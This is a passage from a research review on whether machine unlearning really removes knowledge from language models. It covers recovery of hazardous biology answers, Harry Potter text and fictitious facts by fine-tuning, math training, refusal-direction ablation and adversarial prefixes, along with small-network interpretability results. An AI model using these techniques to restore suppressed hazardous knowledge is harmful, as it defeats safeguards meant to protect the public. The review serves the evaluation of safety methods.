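where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero, a world in which the organisation began in 1949 would have produced the same weights after unlearning, apart from chance variation in training.

This definition helps answer a possible objection to recovery tests, which is that a method might remove a subject cleanly but leave a gap that makes it easy to relearn, so that quick relearning looks like recovery. A gap that makes the model favor 1948 over 1949 is itself a record of the date. If the gap only made dates easier to learn, it wouldn't help the model produce a date that the new training left out.

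Earlier researchers had timed how quickly a model relearned forgotten material. Deeb and Roger point out that nobody knew how long a truly ignorant model would take, so the times were hard to interpret. They instead divided each set of facts into five parts of 157, trained the unlearned model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They used four sets:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
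- MMLU questions, grouped so that the groups shared little information
- WMDP questions, without those that relied on the same facts as others
- randomly generated names and birth years, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning

They applied three methods, mostly to Llama 3 8B: RMU, GradDiff and training on incorrect answers. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. They measured success as

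$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For the three sets that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. The rate slightly overstates recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 61.6%, which closes 81% of the gap between guessing and the original score. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge had survived.

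Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%, the retrained model still did well on the forgotten years.

The results for the birthdays were different. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but GradDiff and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%. When the researchers retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, its accuracy reached at most 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% would mean that models unlearned with these two methods were about as accurate after retraining as the model that had never learned the birthdays.

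The two methods may really have removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on such facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. TOFU's facts about fictitious authors are also taught by fine-tuning. But fine-tuned facts don't always disappear so easily. After unlearning with gradient ascent, researchers have restored the names of TOFU authors by training the model on similarly worded questions.

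In another experiment, the researchers kept birthdays in the weights by teaching them to the first half of the model's layers, freezing those layers, and applying unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other people's birthdays stayed at 82%. Retraining on some of the targeted birthdays brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%. The test can therefore detect knowledge that remains in the weights when unlearning suppresses it for some individuals and not for others.

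Fine-tuning a model on some of the forgotten facts might not recover the others if a separate mechanism hides each one, because undoing one mechanism wouldn't undo the rest. Recovery also depends on the training settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and had to search a wider range of settings than usual to restore its accuracy. An evaluator who tried only one setting might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

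### Relearning from loosely related text

Recovery doesn't require a sample of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on public material related to the test questions but not answering them. For WMDP, they had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge from online articles. They asked 70 benchmark questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated the written replies from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 and the original Llama-3-8B averaged 3.69.

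| Unlearning method | Zephyr-7B, unlearned | Zephyr-7B, relearned | Llama-3-8B, unlearned | Llama-3-8B, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| GradDiff | 1.29 | 6.13 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| KL minimisation | 2.19 | 6.14 | 2.61 | 3.93 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 1.38 | 3.47 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 | 1.06 | 3.43 |

(KL minimisation is gradient ascent with an extra loss that keeps predictions on retained text close to the original model's.)

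These gains are large, but the ratings depend partly on how relevant and readable the answers are, and unlearning had left Zephyr-7B writing broken text. Any training on fluent English might have raised the ratings somewhat. Three of the relearned Zephyr models scored above the original, which is hard to explain by recovered facts. It would be fairer to compare the relearned models with a model that had never known the answers and was trained on the same paragraphs.

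An experiment with copyrighted text is more convincing. Hu and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B to memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They gave it the first half of each of fifteen 80-word passages and compared its continuations with the book. The ROUGE-L overlap was 0.84 before unlearning and 0.19 after gradient ascent. Fine-tuning then raised it to 0.78, although the training data contained only general facts about the main characters, which could not have taught the model the excerpt's wording. With NPO instead of gradient ascent, the overlap fell to 0.03 and rose to 0.72 after fine-tuning.

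Relearning also recovered book titles in TOFU. An unlearned model wrongly gave "Tensor Law" as a book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After training on questions that mentioned another of his books but not "Le Petit Sultan", it correctly answered "Le Petit Sultan". More than 70% of such attempts succeeded when the unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, and so did too much relearning.

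To study why related text helps, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark" a set number of times. They made the model forget the lists, then retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". The table gives the share of 100 test prompts that it answered with "Mark".

| Retraining | Pair had appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
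|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

"Mark" is a common name that a model might produce by luck, but the model never produced it when the pair had appeared only once, so the higher rates must reflect a link between the names that unlearning had left in place. The model had memorised its training lists exactly, including pairs that appeared once. The experiment can't show whether the zeros for that pair mean that unlearning removed the weak link or that retraining was too weak to revive it.

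Retraining on less closely related text brought "Mark" back less often. The passages that ended in "Anthony" restored it in 100% of cases, compared with 20% for women's names and 9% for gibberish.

### What school mathematics brought back

Text about influenza might contain clues to questions about it. An informal study from August 2026 avoided this problem by fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It covered six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on hazardous biology by a different method. The methods included ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, which are modified versions of RMU and NPO, and IDK-AP, which trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions under letter scoring.

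| Unlearning method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

After training on arithmetic problems, a model unlearned with RMU regained 92% of its lost accuracy, while its MMLU score fell by 3.3 points. The problems contained no virology, so the weights must still have held the answers.

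After training on mathematics, the GradDiff model's biology score rose by 27.7 points, but its MMLU score rose by 29.8. The unlearned model had been guessing on every subject, and the mathematics training repaired that general fault. The study's author therefore doubts that the gain shows recovered knowledge, and it certainly doesn't show that GradDiff had hidden biology in particular. But mathematics training can't teach biology, so any biology knowledge the repaired model used had survived the damage.

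A model can score well above 25% on these questions without knowing the material, so it is uncertain how much knowledge it used. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data had little chance to learn the subject, yet they scored 40% and 41% on the same test. After fine-tuning, IDK-AP did no better, at 40.4%, and NPO-ILU did only slightly better, at 44.3%. Both may have regained only some ability to compare answer options. RMU's score of 69.5% is far too high to explain that way.

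The August study also tested whether the models were merely refusing to answer. Refusal in chat models often depends on a single direction in the activations, and removing that direction can make a model answer. The test is valid only if the direction controls refusal, which was clearly true only for ILU-RMU. Removing the direction cut that model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but didn't restore its biology accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points.

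This failure alone would have been misleading, because the model still had the knowledge and the refusal test had targeted the wrong obstacle. Removing a different direction from the same model, one based on how unlearning had changed its activations on forget-set text, raised biology accuracy from 34.3% to 57.9%. Removing this forget-set direction, which Arditi and Chughtai had first tried on Zephyr-7B, also raised accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 26.6% to 56.4% for NPO, with MMLU roughly unchanged. It produced no confirmed gain for GradDiff or NPO-ILU, although both had gained from mathematics training.

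The author then read a sample of written answers to questions where the chosen option had changed. Only 40% of the RMU answers and 47% of the ILU-RMU answers contained reasoning that supported the correct option. The rest either did not support it or contradicted it. Judging by the percentages, each sample probably had about 30 answers, so the true shares could be almost 20 points higher or lower.

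These figures are less damaging when compared with those for questions the same models had answered correctly all along, where only 63% and 60% of the answers had supporting reasoning. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearned models' general difficulty in writing about biology. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, even after its accuracy at choosing the right letter had more than doubled. Such a model would be little help to a person, but it couldn't choose the right letter that often without some information about the answer.

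### When the test itself supplies information

Feng and colleagues object that many recovery tests put new information into the model. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had never learned about these authors, so a similar gain in an unlearned model wouldn't prove that knowledge had survived.

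They attribute the gain to accidental patterns in TOFU. They also say each question is about a different person, but the test has ten questions for each author. If some authors appeared in both the training and test questions, part of the gain could come from ordinary learning. In either case, an evaluator needs to compare the result with a model that never learned the facts, such as the one that scored 31.2% on the birthdays.

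Their second argument concerns the adversarial prefixes that had raised RMU's biology accuracy to 53.9%. A prefix of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Encoding the answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so Feng and colleagues calculate that encoding the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes 1,430 bits. A prefix could in principle contain those answers.

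Łucki and colleagues found their prefixes using fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. The search had no direct access to the other answers, so it couldn't simply have written them into a prefix, even one with room for them.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues provides better support for their concern. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it had memorised the questions, then used that copy and seven of the questions to search for a prefix. Adding the prefix to the ordinary model's prompts raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix carried knowledge about the forget set into the model. Another possible explanation is that it made the model better at using clues in the options or facts it already knew. Either explanation weakens the case for recovery, because the same kind of prefix raised accuracy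 in a model that had not been made to forget anything.

They also criticize narrow measures of success. Fine-tuning restored unlearned Zephyr models' accuracy at choosing the answer letter, but not their accuracy when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the full answers. The difference was largest for NPO. Recovery was also quicker when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. Similarly, Hu and colleagues could easily restore the multiple-choice answers of a model unlearned with RMU, but not its ability to complete sentences.

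Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a recovery test may add, and that they test models in the ways people will use them. The second recommendation matters most for judging whether recovered knowledge is useful, but success in one format is enough to show that the weights hold the information.

### How slowly an ignorant model learns

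The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues provide the comparison that earlier relearning tests lacked. Because these models never learned most of the hazardous biology, their response to further training shows what relearning looks like when there is little knowledge to recover.

The researchers trained the filtered models on the WMDP forget set, which contains 24,453 papers, including those the test questions were based on. They went through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. At the end, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning, and they withstood more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. By contrast, the accuracy of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B rose from 29.9% to 61.6% after training on ten examples that didn't contain the answers.

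The two results come from different models and kinds of training data, so the ratio between them isn't a precise measure. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that a better attack might have extracted more from their models. For a closer comparison, they applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model. This method pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original direction, much as RMU does. They then fine-tuned this model and the filtered ones on WikiText.

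During training on WikiText, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. WikiText evidently doesn't supply the answers, so the model with circuit breaking must have already contained them. Before this training, circuit breaking had produced slightly lower multiple-choice scores than filtering, so an evaluator using the near-random criterion would have wrongly concluded that the model with circuit breaking had less of the knowledge.

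The filtered models and the models with circuit breaking also performed differently when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well, since a model can use a fact in the prompt without having learned it before. The models with circuit breaking did poorly even with the abstract. Lack of knowledge can't explain that, so something must have disrupted how they processed the subject.

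An attack that altered the filtered models' activations, tuned on 32 practice questions, was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice accuracy. It failed when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than restoring the missing knowledge.

Training on deliberately false biology had a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the forget-set papers with incorrect facts, hoping to make the filtered models even harder to teach. Training on these papers often raised the models' scores instead. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suggest that exposure to the subject helped the models use clues in the questions. Accuracy can therefore rise modestly even when neither the weights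 nor the new training data contain the answers.

### Which recoveries survive the objection

RMU's recovery after mathematics training is the least likely to be the result of relearning, because the training material was unrelated to biology and the final score was almost 30 points higher than those of the filtered models. The same argument supports the recovery from ten retain-set examples.

The WikiText result makes Doshi and Stickland's recovery from ordinary web pages look like stronger evidence that the knowledge remained. General web pages may contain more biology than WikiText, but models that had never learned the material resisted 10,000 steps of training on the papers themselves. Another model therefore probably did not learn most of the answers from 1,000 steps of general text.

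Deeb and Roger's 88% recovery rate is also reasonably good evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. They chose facts that shared little information, and they found that training a model on some people's birthdays did little to help it answer questions about other birthdays it had never learned. For the facts learned in pretraining, they had no control model that had never learned them. But when O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on multiple-choice questions, its score rose by only about two points, so familiarity with the format is unlikely to explain a return to nearly the original score.

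Multiple-choice clues can't explain the recovered *Harry Potter* passages, because the model had to write the missing text. The ratings for written WMDP answers are weaker evidence, since better writing could have raised them. Recoveries that use adversarial prefixes are weaker still, as are any that stop at around 40% on the full biology test.

### Small networks with readable weights

In all these experiments, researchers infer what the weights contain from a model's behaviour. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead used networks small enough to inspect directly. Each two-layer network learns a logical rule about a list of on-off variables. The rule has several clauses, each a set of variables such as 6, 10, 11 and 15, and the network should answer yes if every variable in at least one clause is on. After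 training, the clauses are visible as patterns of large weights in the first layer.

The researchers made each network stop recognising one clause while still recognising the others. They did this with gradient ascent and with task vectors, a method that finds the change in weights that strengthens a skill and applies the opposite change. For comparison, they trained a student network to imitate the original on data without the target clause. They then tried to restore the clause, counting it as recovered if the network recognised at least 80% of the clause's examples within 60 passes through the data.

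| Method | Training on the target clause | Training only on other clauses | Distance from the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 passes, all runs | 37 passes, 46% of runs | 0.000 to 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 passes, all runs | 14 passes, 83% of runs | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Student network | 17 passes, all runs | Never | 0.989 to 1.013 |

The number of passes is the median for runs that succeeded. A distance of 0 means the weights for the clause point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are at right angles to that direction. Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the pattern, although the networks no longer recognised the clause at all. The student networks didn't have the original pattern, and training on other clauses never produced it.

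More than half the attempts to recover a clause after gradient ascent failed, even though the weights had hardly moved on average. One failed attempt can therefore be weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. As a rough illustration, suppose removal and suppression are equally likely beforehand, and recovery always fails after removal but fails 54% of the time after suppression. A failed attempt then raises the probability of removal from 50% to only 65%.

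Relearning speed was also weak evidence of retained knowledge in these networks. Students that had never seen the clause learned it in 17 passes, only about twice as many as the networks that still held it needed. Training on other clauses separated the two groups more clearly, because it restored the clause only in networks that had learned it before.

Kodama and colleagues also examined how unrelated training could bring a clause back. The erasure might have been so slight that any small disturbance undid it, or the training might have pulled the weights back to their old positions. They measured what share of the weight change during recovery lay along the line of the original erasure. After task-vector erasure, this share averaged between 91% and 100%, whereas random changes to a clause of four variables would average about 42%. The measure doesn't distinguish moving back along that line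 from moving further away, but the clause's return suggests that the weights moved back.

This is probably because the clauses share neurons, so training that improves recognition of one clause can also restore the weights for another. Something similar might explain why training on mathematics problems can undo RMU in a language model. But a rule with a few clauses is far simpler than a language model's knowledge of biology, and Kodama and colleagues leave for future work whether their findings apply to larger models.
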